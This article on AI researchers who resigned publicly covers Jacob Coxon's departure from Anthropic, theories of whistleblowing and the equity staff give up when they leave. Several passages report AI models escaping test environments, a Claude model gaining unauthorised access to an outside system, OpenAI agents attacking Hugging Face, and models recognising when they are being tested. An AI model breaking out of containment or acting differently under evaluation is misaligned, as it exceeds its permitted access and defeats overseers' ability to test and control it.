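# Whistleblowing and public resignation by AI researchers: forfeited equity, disclosure and the accountability of developers

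## Researchers who leave AI companies in public: the background

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, some of their researchers have resigned publicly, saying they object to how their employer or the whole industry behaves. Some gave up very valuable shares, others kept theirs, and a few lost their jobs after the company accused them of leaking. Journalists often call all of them whistleblowers, though the word has a narrower meaning.

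### What staff can see

Employees use new models long before the public does. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Jacob Coxon, then a new researcher at OpenAI, got early access in late 2023 to a system that colleagues called Q*, the company's first model to reason through a problem in steps, and tried it on a hard crossword. OpenAI didn't release a preview of o1, its first public reasoning model, until September 2024, so for most of a year only insiders knew from experience what was coming.

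Incidents can take about as long to surface. In January 2026 a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that should have had no connection to the open internet. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found the case in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. No outsider could have run that search. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, gave Anthropic its highest mark of the summer, a C+, based on evidence up to 3 June. The break-in had happened more than four months before that date, but the graders had no way of knowing about it.

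Anthropic's own staff seem to have missed it for just as long, which suggests that insiders have a limited view. An employee sees one team's work, some chat channels and whatever test results colleagues share.

Staff at AI companies still see far more than anyone else. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, that independent researchers have since alleged further escapes that OpenAI did not disclose. Some OpenAI employees are in a position to know whether that is true. Staff also hear the arguments before a release, while outsiders mostly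 learn only the outcome. These arguments include whether a test result is bad enough to hold a model back, and whether the company can drop a round of checks because a competitor is close.

### Accountability and its forums

An outside body needs information about a developer before it can use any power to hold that developer to account. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company's blog post about safety does not by itself amount to accountability, because it gives no one a way to question the company.

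A frontier developer is accountable to some degree to seven forums, which differ a good deal in what they can ask and do.

| Forum | How it gets answers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Questions executives directly | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Staff | Ask in meetings and internal channels | Withhold their labour or leave |
| Investors | Read company filings and question management | Sell, refuse new money, vote their shares |
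| Third-party evaluators | Use whatever access the company grants | Publish findings |
| Regulators | Demand what the law entitles them to | Fine the company or order changes |
| Courts | Compel documents and sworn testimony once there is a case | Award damages, issue orders |
| Public | Has no right to an answer | Stop buying, press elected officials |

Investors gained a new source of information in the autumn of 2026. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a company that wants to list on a US exchange must first publish a prospectus, the S-1. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to describe their risks in this document, perhaps including existential ones.

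A researcher who resigns can give information to one of these forums, or alert it that there is something to ask about, but does not have a forum's power to summon the company or punish it.

### Pay in shares

Leaving is expensive because frontier developers pay their researchers partly in equity. The company grants an employee shares, or rights to shares, which the employee earns over time in a process called vesting. Technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years and start with a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. For example, an employee with a $4 million grant and a one-year cliff would get nothing if they left after eleven months. At twelve months, a quarter of the grant, $1 million, would vest, followed by about $83,000 each month until the end of the fourth year. Employees normally keep the equity that has vested by their last day of work and lose the rest.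 Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees may be unable to turn even vested equity into cash until the company lists on a stock exchange or arranges a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had a Cambridge degree and two medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had tried commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people new to AI research. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code before other teams shape its behaviour. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models. Nobody seems to have thought of him as a campaigner. A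 former colleague, Will DePue, told Hindustan Times that Coxon was a "normal researcher", and a friend had once failed to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world.

The researcher moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, he told The Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted in Queally's *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*. A week before he resigned, he switched from pretraining to safety research there, but the switch did not help. He said he first decided only to leave, and later concluded that a public exit might do some good.

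Coxon explained his resignation in seven posts on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) copied in full. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability and improves itself. According to Coxon, the people building it believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. He wrote that many at OpenAI carry on because they have not taken in what is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but expect everyone else to act irresponsibly and so feel bound to get there first.

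In the thread, he mainly objected to that last piece of reasoning. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave as people intend. He argued that attempting it at racing speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists, and that a private company's Slack is the wrong place to take such a gamble. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for US companies to agree to slow down. He was more worried about a global race, and thought that preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

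The thread ended with an appeal to researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", which they can do without quitting. Fortune took this as a call for other employees to follow his lead, but when an interviewer asked him directly, he said he did not necessarily think "leaving and abandoning" the companies was the answer.

The posts had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September, when Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview in which Coxon explained what had happened to his equity. He had been at Anthropic for four months. Staff there must stay six months before any stock vests, he said, so he left with none. He still held equity in OpenAI. The English version of a later report by the news agency AFP, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (The Standard, 2026), says he left before his shares "fully" vested, which might suggest that he kept some.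 The French version, *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (Boursorama, 2026), says he resigned before acquiring his Anthropic shares, which agrees with what he told Axios.

Investors valued OpenAI at a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026. At Stanford University on 9 November, Coxon called his OpenAI stake "blood money" but admitted he was reluctant to part with it. After some ridicule online, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. Giving up the Anthropic grant removed one motive for talking up that company, but it does not affect whether his forecasts are right.

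In interviews, Jacob Coxon narrowed the charge considerably. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process" in the future. According to Gonzales, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was cutting corners at present. He told CBS News that current AI is safe for people to use day to day and poses no imminent threat to humanity (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*). He saw the danger in more powerful systems that could act in the physical world without human control, or that people could misuse to develop biological weapons.

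In the Wall Street Journal interview, Coxon described Anthropic's safety efforts as earnest, but he had come to believe that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together. He therefore objects to taking part in the race at all, and a company could be the most responsible player, follow all its own safety procedures, and still be open to that objection. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him in much the same way, treating the safety work as real but inadequate to the pressure on it. This is also why Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower, which Mills's headline gave him. He says that he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

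### What he witnessed and what he predicted

Coxon's first-hand evidence is fairly modest. He heard colleagues at Anthropic speak of "crunch time" and "endgame", and told WIRED that these were literal quotes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He heard senior people express fears that they soften for reporters. He also told Axios that models recognise when they are being tested, and that this is now a routine part of working with them.

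Some current employees of AI companies have supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct about what he and his colleagues believe, and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, The Free Press Journal reports. These replies do not confirm everything in the thread. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036 and Coxon's ends around 2030, so Hubinger's reply supports the fear more than the date. Coxon also spoke of a "consensus", but two people who chose to answer in public are not a representative sample of either company's staff.

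He spent four months at Anthropic, nearly all of them in pretraining, so the fact that he saw no compromise on safety there is only weak evidence that none took place. He had also left OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so his account of that attack presumably comes from published reports or former colleagues.

His other claims are forecasts. He predicts that competition will push Anthropic into cutting corners, which is plausible, but he reported no instance of it. His dates depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told AFP in November that the process might compress decades of research into months. His three years in pretraining make him a well-informed judge of how fast models improve, but that experience is much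 less useful for judging how a system far beyond today's would behave. On that question, he relies on the same considerations as everyone else.

In November Coxon accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. This is partly a forecast, but it is also a claim about the company's present intentions, which a board or a regulator could check. By then he had spoken to one public body, the New York City Council, at a hearing on 5 October where he called the companies extremely reckless, according to news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026).

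### Main departures, 2023 to 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 on which people more senior than Coxon had said much the same. The list below includes dismissals in disputes over safety or confidential information.

- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google so that he can speak freely about the dangers of AI.
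- **February 2024:** William Saunders leaves OpenAI's safety research; in September he testifies to a US Senate subcommittee.
- **April 2024:** Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI, having lost confidence that it will act responsibly as its systems near human-level ability.
- **April 2024:** OpenAI dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigns and writes that safety has taken second place to products.
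- **August 2024:** Suchir Balaji leaves OpenAI; in October he says publicly that its use of copyrighted training data breaks the law.
- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, leaves to work on policy independently.
- **January 2025:** Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, says that the pace of AI development terrifies him.
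- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, leaves with a letter that warns of a world "in peril" but gives few specifics, as Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, notes.
- **February 2026:** Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, criticises the company's advertising plans in The New York Times, BBC News reports.
- **August 2026:** Joe Benton leaves Anthropic's safety team for METR and later warns that humanity may not survive the race to build machines smarter than people.
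- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic.
- **Autumn 2026:** OpenAI fires three safety researchers, a case that thezvi, in *AI #192*, lists among the week's news.

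## Whistleblowing, resignation in protest, leaking and internal dissent

The departures listed above include protests, an allegation of lawbreaking and dismissals over confidential information, while many colleagues with the same worries stayed and argued their case internally. Outsiders can act on some of these more easily than others. A regulator can investigate an alleged breach of the law, but can do very little with a resignation letter in which a researcher warns that the whole industry is heading for disaster.

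### What counts as whistleblowing

Most later research uses the definition of whistleblowing that the American management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). By their definition, whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to act on them.

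The membership condition excludes journalists and outside security researchers but includes people who left years ago. Near and Miceli add that the member must lack the authority to stop the practice, since an executive who can end it has no need to report it. They also count as whistleblowers people whose job is to report problems, such as internal auditors, who may face unofficial pressure to keep quiet. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher at an AI company who reports a bad test result as part of the job could still be a whistleblower.

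Whistleblowing also requires a disclosure, which later writers define more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists five elements that definitions usually share: an insider, non-public information, illegal or immoral activity, a route outside the normal chain of command, and an intention to solve the problem. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who worked at the blood-testing company Theranos and told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about how well its products worked.

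The third condition, wrongdoing under the employer's control, is harder to define. Near and Miceli follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating an organisation's activity as legitimate if its members and society accept its authority to carry it out. That acceptance can change. Some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and the practice lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept it. A member who dislikes something the organisation has the authority to do, and suggests improvements, is a dissenter but not a whistleblower.

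Scholars disagree most about who must receive a disclosure for it to count as whistleblowing. Some count only disclosures to outsiders, while Near and Miceli also include complaints made inside the organisation, partly because nobody had yet tested whether the two work differently. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* allows either, provided that the whistleblower is not authorised to contact the recipient. According to *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011), American activists of the 1970s wanted to break through organisational secrecy, whereas in the 1990s policy makers in some countries came to prefer that staff raise concerns internally, so that firms could fix problems without a scandal. Most accounts accept a newspaper as a recipient, although it cannot order a company to act and can only alert people who can.

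### Resigning, leaking and staying

A person who resigns in protest leaves and says publicly that they object to what the employer is doing. They do not have to reveal a secret or allege that the employer broke the law. Outsiders learn that an insider no longer wants to take part, which is informative but gives an investigator little to check. Someone who also reveals a hidden practice when leaving is both a protester and a whistleblower.

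De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, defines a whistleblower as someone who acts alone to report wrongdoing, either to superiors or to outside bodies such as regulators and the media, and protesters as people who act as a group, through stop-work meetings inside the organisation or marches and pickets outside it. He thinks people often move from one role to the other, and gives the example of Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission. In December 1998, after official channels had failed him, van Buitenen sent a 34-page letter and 600 pages of documents to the president of the Greens in the European Parliament, and the party then used his evidence in its campaign.

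A lone researcher who resigns in protest fits this scheme badly, because De Maria treats solo protest as a departure from the norm. His definition also requires the whistleblower to suffer for the disclosure, which seems a mistake, because an employee whose company thanks them and fixes the problem has done the same thing as one whose company fires them. The scheme is more useful for describing what a resignation can lead to. Coxon, for example, tried to turn a solo act into a collective one by appealing to researchers at the labs.

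*Leaking* describes how information gets out, whether or not it exposes wrongdoing. Someone who anonymously gives a reporter the date of a product launch has leaked but is not a whistleblower. Anonymously revealing that the company hid an accident is both leaking and whistleblowing, since a whistleblower can be anonymous. Near and Miceli mention Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate scandal.

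Leakers usually break a promise of confidentiality. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* argues that breaking such a promise can be right and still leave a "moral residue", such as a duty to apologise or make up for it. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls the unauthorised taking and disclosure of classified information a form of "political vigilantism", but one that can be justifiable if the leaker shows restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. Corporate secrets have weaker claims to protection than military ones, but her test applies to them fairly well. A researcher who leaks a summary of a concealed accident passes it much more easily than one who posts the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

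Internal dissenters stay at the company and object in meetings or on its chat channels, or refuse particular tasks. They can press for a specific change with full knowledge of the facts and without breaking any promise. Outsiders rarely hear of this dissent, so it is very hard for them to tell how much there is or whether it works.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of the choice between leaving and speaking up in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He asked what people do when a firm, school or government they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers learn from exit that something is wrong, but not much about what. They learn more from voice, but speaking up takes effort and may achieve nothing. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that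 makes people slower to leave and so gives them a reason to try voice first. Near and Miceli adopt these terms and class whistleblowing as voice.

Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline early and complain most effectively. If they have somewhere better to go, they leave, and the organisation loses the members who might have forced it to improve. His example was the Nigerian railways, which kept serving customers badly despite competition from trucks. The shippers who would have complained most switched to trucks, and the railways did not need to win them back because they could rely on public money.

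AI research seems to fit this description. A researcher unhappy at one frontier developer can usually get a job at another. A group of OpenAI employees who disagreed with its direction left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike joined them in the same month he resigned from OpenAI, and Coxon made the same move in 2026. Each move was reasonable for the person making it, but together they probably left OpenAI with fewer people who would object to a hasty release.

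Hirschman also held that voice works better when the speaker can credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The dispute was over who should run the company, and it is unclear whether staff would act together over a safety decision. Still, the episode suggests that the option of leaving strengthens voice when many people threaten to use it at once, although individual departures weaken it.

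Hirschman also saw a special difficulty with organisations whose output affects everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Because such people cannot fully exit, they may stay in the belief that things would get worse without them. Hirschman was wary of this reasoning, since it can justify staying however bad things become. An AI researcher who fears a global catastrophe faces the same difficulty, because leaving the company offers no protection from it. The Anthropic staff whom Coxon described, who feel bound to get there first, reason in a similar way. The other response is to resign publicly and use voice from outside. Researchers who do this lose access to new information, but their employer no longer has a hold over what they do next.

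Whether people speak up seems to depend heavily on whether they expect it to work. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which approached 12,000 randomly selected federal employees and heard back from 65 per cent. About 80 per cent of respondents put the likely effect of a report among the two factors that mattered most to them, while about 40 per cent put protection from retaliation there. Protection might matter to more employees at an AI developer, because private companies can generally dismiss staff more easily than the federal government can. The weight respondents gave to a report's likely effect is a reason to expect silence wherever employees think that management has already made up its mind.

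### De George: preventing serious harm

Philosophers who write about whistleblowing tend to assume that it needs justification because employees owe their employers some loyalty. One reply, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that employment is an exchange of money for labour and creates no duty of loyalty. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) also asks whether anyone can have a duty to blow the whistle, since whistleblowers often face demotion, dismissal or even prison.

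Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, answers by weighing loyalty against harm. Employees have a duty of loyalty to the firm, and they also have a duty to prevent harm to others. If the harm is serious enough, the second duty outweighs the first, and going public becomes permissible. Nobody, however, has to make a huge personal sacrifice for little or no benefit to others, so it becomes obligatory only if the sacrifice is likely to achieve something. De George turned this into five conditions for engineers and other workers who know that a product is unsafe. They run as follows, in a shortened form of the text that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*:

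1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors.
3. The superiors have not dealt with the problem, and the employee has exhausted every internal channel, including the board.
4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

Meeting the first three conditions makes disclosure permissible, and meeting all five makes it obligatory. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a model due for release next week gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. She reports this to her manager and then to the board, and they decide to go ahead. She may now go public, and she must if she also has the test report and a regulator has the power to stop the release. If no regulator has that power and publicity is unlikely to stop the company, she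 is not obliged to disclose, although the model is just as dangerous. Under De George's conditions, then, an insider's obligation depends partly on how effective the outside forums are.

Another American philosopher, Michael Davis, makes the main objection, which is that the theory fits real whistleblowers badly. They usually suffer badly for speaking out and often fail to prevent the harm, so the fifth condition would excuse nearly all of them, including people whom the public admires for having done their duty. Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly had opposed the launch, but he is one of the standard examples of a whistleblower even though he gave his best-known testimony, to a presidential commission, after the shuttle had exploded and killed its crew, when it was too late to prevent the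 harm.

De George's defenders reply that Davis misreads both the theory and the case. Boisjoly could not save that crew, but the commission's findings could protect later ones. De George also offered his conditions as a rule of thumb, so a few awkward cases do not refute them. This reply seems right about Challenger, but it helps less with AI, where the worst predicted harms have no precedent. Nobody can document a catastrophe that has not happened, and a disclosure at one company may not prevent it if a competitor carries on. An insider with the fears Coxon describes could hardly satisfy the fourth and fifth conditions, so De George would let them choose whether to blow the whistle.

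### Davis: avoiding complicity

Davis starts from what the insider is doing, and puts much less weight on what the disclosure will achieve. His argument, in outline, is that a person must reveal what they know if all of the following hold:

1. The information comes from their work for the organisation.
2. They belong to it voluntarily.
3. They believe that the organisation, though legitimate in general, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
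4. They believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong if they do not speak publicly.
5. Both beliefs are true, and they have good reason to hold them.

Davis's conditions rest on the premise that people must not take part in a serious wrong. Whether whistleblowing is likely to succeed no longer matters, since an accomplice has a duty to stop helping even if that doesn't stop the crime. The person's job also matters. If a payroll clerk and a pretraining researcher at the same company learn the same secret, De George's conditions treat them alike, while Davis's apply much more strongly to the researcher, whose work goes directly into the model.

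Critics object that the theory leaves out former employees, whose work can no longer contribute to wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who revealed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Most people consider both whistleblowers. Kline argues in *On complicity theory* that Davis also cannot explain why the public supports whistleblowers. Presumably people are grateful for the protection and care little about whether the whistleblower avoids complicity.

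A defender of Davis can reply that he is explaining when an insider has a duty to speak, and that someone without this duty may still speak for other good reasons. A defender can also reply that past work can go on contributing after a person leaves, since AI developers can reuse a departed researcher's code and training methods in later models. These replies preserve much of the theory. But if quitting does end a person's contribution, Davis gives them no reason to speak on the way out, and a silent resignation would be enough. To explain why a researcher should both leave and speak, we have to return to the harm to other people that De George started with.

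Researchers who resign from AI companies often sound closer to Davis's view. Coxon, for example, no longer wanted to take part in the gamble. But the case for listening to him depends on how likely and serious the harm is.

### Four hard cases

Everyone in the table is a current or former member of a frontier developer, so they all meet the membership condition. They differ on the other three conditions.

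| Case | Disclosure | Wrongdoing under the employer's control | Recipient able to act | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of future danger but alleges no breach (Coxon) | Very little that was not already public | Lawful conduct that he considers reckless | The public, later a city council | Resignation in protest |
| Refuses a silence agreement (Kokotajlo) | None in the refusal itself | Possibly the agreement | Nobody, until he describes the terms | Refusal; whistleblowing if he reveals improper terms |
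| Loses a job over contact with an evaluator (Korbak, Balesni and Wang) | Yes, if non-public material changed hands | Depends on what the material showed | Partly: an evaluator can publish but cannot give orders | Whistleblowing if the material exposed wrongdoing or a hidden danger; otherwise unauthorised sharing |
| Agrees with the critic publicly and stays (Hubinger) | A frank assessment of his own field | None alleged | The public | Public candour; internal dissent if he also presses for change |

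Coxon comes closest to describing a practice when he tells Mills that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. That is a criticism of how colleagues think, and no regulator could act on it. His claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private is more promising. If he had named an executive and a date, and the executive had told investors something different, he would have disclosed a possible deception that somebody could check.

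Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI shows that a refusal can matter without being a disclosure. Refusing only kept him free to speak out. Once outsiders knew about the terms he had refused, however, they could judge the company's use of such agreements.

The dismissed researchers are the hardest to classify because their classification depends on what they shared and why. An evaluator that already works with the company might be an authorised contact for some purposes, in which case Oxford University Press's definition would not apply. An employer will naturally call the sharing a breach of confidence, and the employees may call it safety work, but whether the information exposed a wrong does not depend on either label.

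Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and revealed at least as much. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger added that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but insisted that it is trying its best. Nobody calls him a whistleblower, presumably because he kept his job and accused no one. It is a little odd, then, that Mills's headline calls Coxon one. Reporters seem to use the word because Coxon resigned, though none of the definitions mentions resignation.

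The word "whistleblower" fits Suchir Balaji much better. He alleged that a specific practice under OpenAI's control infringed copyright, and a court can decide whether he was right.

### Dangers that break no law

Near and Miceli's definition is hard to apply to cases like Coxon's because the conduct he fears is mostly lawful. A company may legally train a more capable model even if its own staff think the result could be catastrophic. The word "immoral" in the definition is broad enough to cover this, but if it includes any practice that an insider considers immoral, every employee who voices a serious ethical objection is a whistleblower.

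Their test of legitimacy is more interesting here. When Coxon objected to settling such a gamble on a company's Slack, he in effect denied that the companies have the authority to make this decision. Authority in Weber's sense depends on whether members and society accept it. Some staff have stopped accepting it, most have stayed, and governments have so far let development go ahead, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the practice is legitimate.

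*Whistleblowing for employees*, the British government's guidance, says workers can report past and present incidents, as well as something they believe will happen in the near future. The harder requirement to meet is that the report must concern one of certain types of wrongdoing.

A better approach is to let whistleblowing cover dangers as well as wrongs, as De George's conditions already do, but to require the insider to reveal a particular fact about the danger that outsiders did not have and could check. General warnings remain protest, however sincere and well informed. Under this definition, an Anthropic employee who had noticed the January 2026 break-in and told a regulator about it in February would have been a whistleblower, even if no law had required the company to report it.

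## Unvested equity: what leaving costs and what the cost shows

A general warning from a former insider is hard to check, so people look for other reasons to believe it. After Coxon resigned, many reasoned that he must mean what he says because he gave up shares. To judge that argument, we need to know how much a researcher loses by leaving on a given day, and what others can infer from a willingness to lose it.

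### How much a researcher loses

On paper, the loss is the value of the grant multiplied by the share of it that has not vested. The real loss can be much larger or smaller, because the share price will move, the researcher might never have had a chance to sell, and the next employer will pay something too. A fuller formula is:

*Loss = (G × u × p × s) + W − N*

G is the value of the grant on the day the company made it, u is the fraction still unvested, p is the expected price at sale divided by the price at grant, and s is the chance of ever being able to sell. W is the salary the researcher would have earned by staying until the grant fully vested, and N is the total pay from the next job, including shares, over the same period.

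Press coverage usually leaves out the last two terms. They matter a lot because unvested equity is mostly pay for work the researcher has not yet done, and someone who leaves can do that work for another employer.

The researcher in this example is invented, as are all the figures in the table. Her $4.8 million grant vests over four years, at $100,000 a month, with the first six months' worth vesting together at a six-month cliff. She expects the share price to rise by half (p = 1.5) and sees an 80 per cent chance of ever selling (s = 0.8). She has two job offers. A non-profit would pay $150,000 a year less than her present salary and give her no shares. A rival developer would match her salary and give her $100,000 a month in equally promising shares, with no cliff.

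| Leaves at | Keeps (grant value) | Forfeits (grant value) | Forfeits after adjusting for p and s | Loss if she joins the non-profit | Loss if she joins the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | $0 | $4.8m | $5.76m | $6.31m | $0.48m |
| Month 7 | $0.7m | $4.1m | $4.92m | $5.43m | $0 |
| Month 30 | $3.0m | $1.8m | $2.16m | $2.39m | $0 |

If she moves to the rival at month 4, she loses only the shares for the four months she has already worked, so the headline figure of $4.8 million would be accurate but quite misleading.

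If she has decided by month 4 to quit, she could wait two months and collect the first $600,000, an eighth of the grant. Leaving at once rather than waiting therefore costs her $600,000, because she would forfeit the rest either way.

No source gives the size of Coxon's grant, so these figures are not estimates of his loss. If he had waited two more months, he would have received a first instalment.

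The price adjustment can outweigh everything else. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a 2024 grant of 14 million options to Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. Each option is a right to buy a share for $1.30. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vests monthly over the following three years. At the end of 2025, about 8.2 million had not vested. If Rao had left then, he would have forfeited a gain of roughly $134 million at the share price of the time, $17.66. At the $83 that investors paid in Anthropic's stock-market listing eleven months later, the gain on the same options was about $667 million. An executive's grant doesn't indicate the size of a researcher's, but a higher share price increases the forfeited gain in the same way for both.

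### Vesting terms at four developers

OpenAI no longer has a vesting cliff, the minimum time employees must stay before any of their equity vests. The company cut this wait from the customary twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the cliff entirely, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources quoted in The Wall Street Journal. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, relays the reported aim of letting new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, sees the change as a way to win scarce engineers from other AI labs.

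Removing the cliff makes an early resignation cheaper, though nobody seems to have had protest in mind. Without a cliff, the hypothetical researcher would leave at month 4 with $400,000 in shares but still forfeit the other $4.4 million.

Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, by Coxon's account. Rao's 2024 grant had a twelve-month cliff, so the company may have shortened it since then or may set different terms for different hires. Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. Most of these units require four years' service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. They also required the company to be listed, so until November 2026 an employee could complete years of service and still hold units that had not fully vested.

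Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004. Its researchers can sell vested Alphabet shares without waiting for a tender offer, so s is close to 1 for them. Google does not publish individual researchers' grants, so outsiders cannot work out what a particular researcher would forfeit.

In the summer of 2025, xAI made a change similar to OpenAI's, Bloomberg Law reports, but it is unclear whether xAI shortened its cliff or dropped it. The company has since become part of SpaceX, whose shares started trading in June 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that SpaceX shares were offered at $135 and later traded at about $147. Staff with SpaceX shares can now see what they are worth, although a lock-up (an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing) may delay a sale.

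### Turning shares into cash

Before a company goes public, staff mostly depend on tender offers to sell their shares, and these offers have become very large. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists three at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* covers Anthropic's 2025 buyback, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes a much bigger sale the next year.

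| Sale | Total | Valuation or price | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5bn | $157bn | Outside investors bought the shares |
| Anthropic, mid-2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5bn | Two years' service; up to 20% of holdings, at most $2m each |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6bn | $500bn | Shares held for two years; at most $30m each |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66bn | $25.91 a share | Open to selected shareholders, including current and former staff |
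| OpenAI, August 2026 | $7bn | $852bn | Open to current and former staff; OpenAI itself bought the shares |

More than 600 people sold OpenAI shares in October 2025, for an average of about $11 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had tripled that limit because investors wanted more shares.

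The two-year conditions act as a further cliff, which affects when staff get cash but not whether they own the shares. Many people who joined OpenAI after it launched ChatGPT had their first chance to sell in October 2025. Former employees could also take part, so a researcher who resigns can still join later sales if the company keeps inviting former staff.

A listing replaces these occasional sales with a public market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and trading began in the third week of November. Under the terms Coxon described, he would have passed the six-month mark shortly before trading began.

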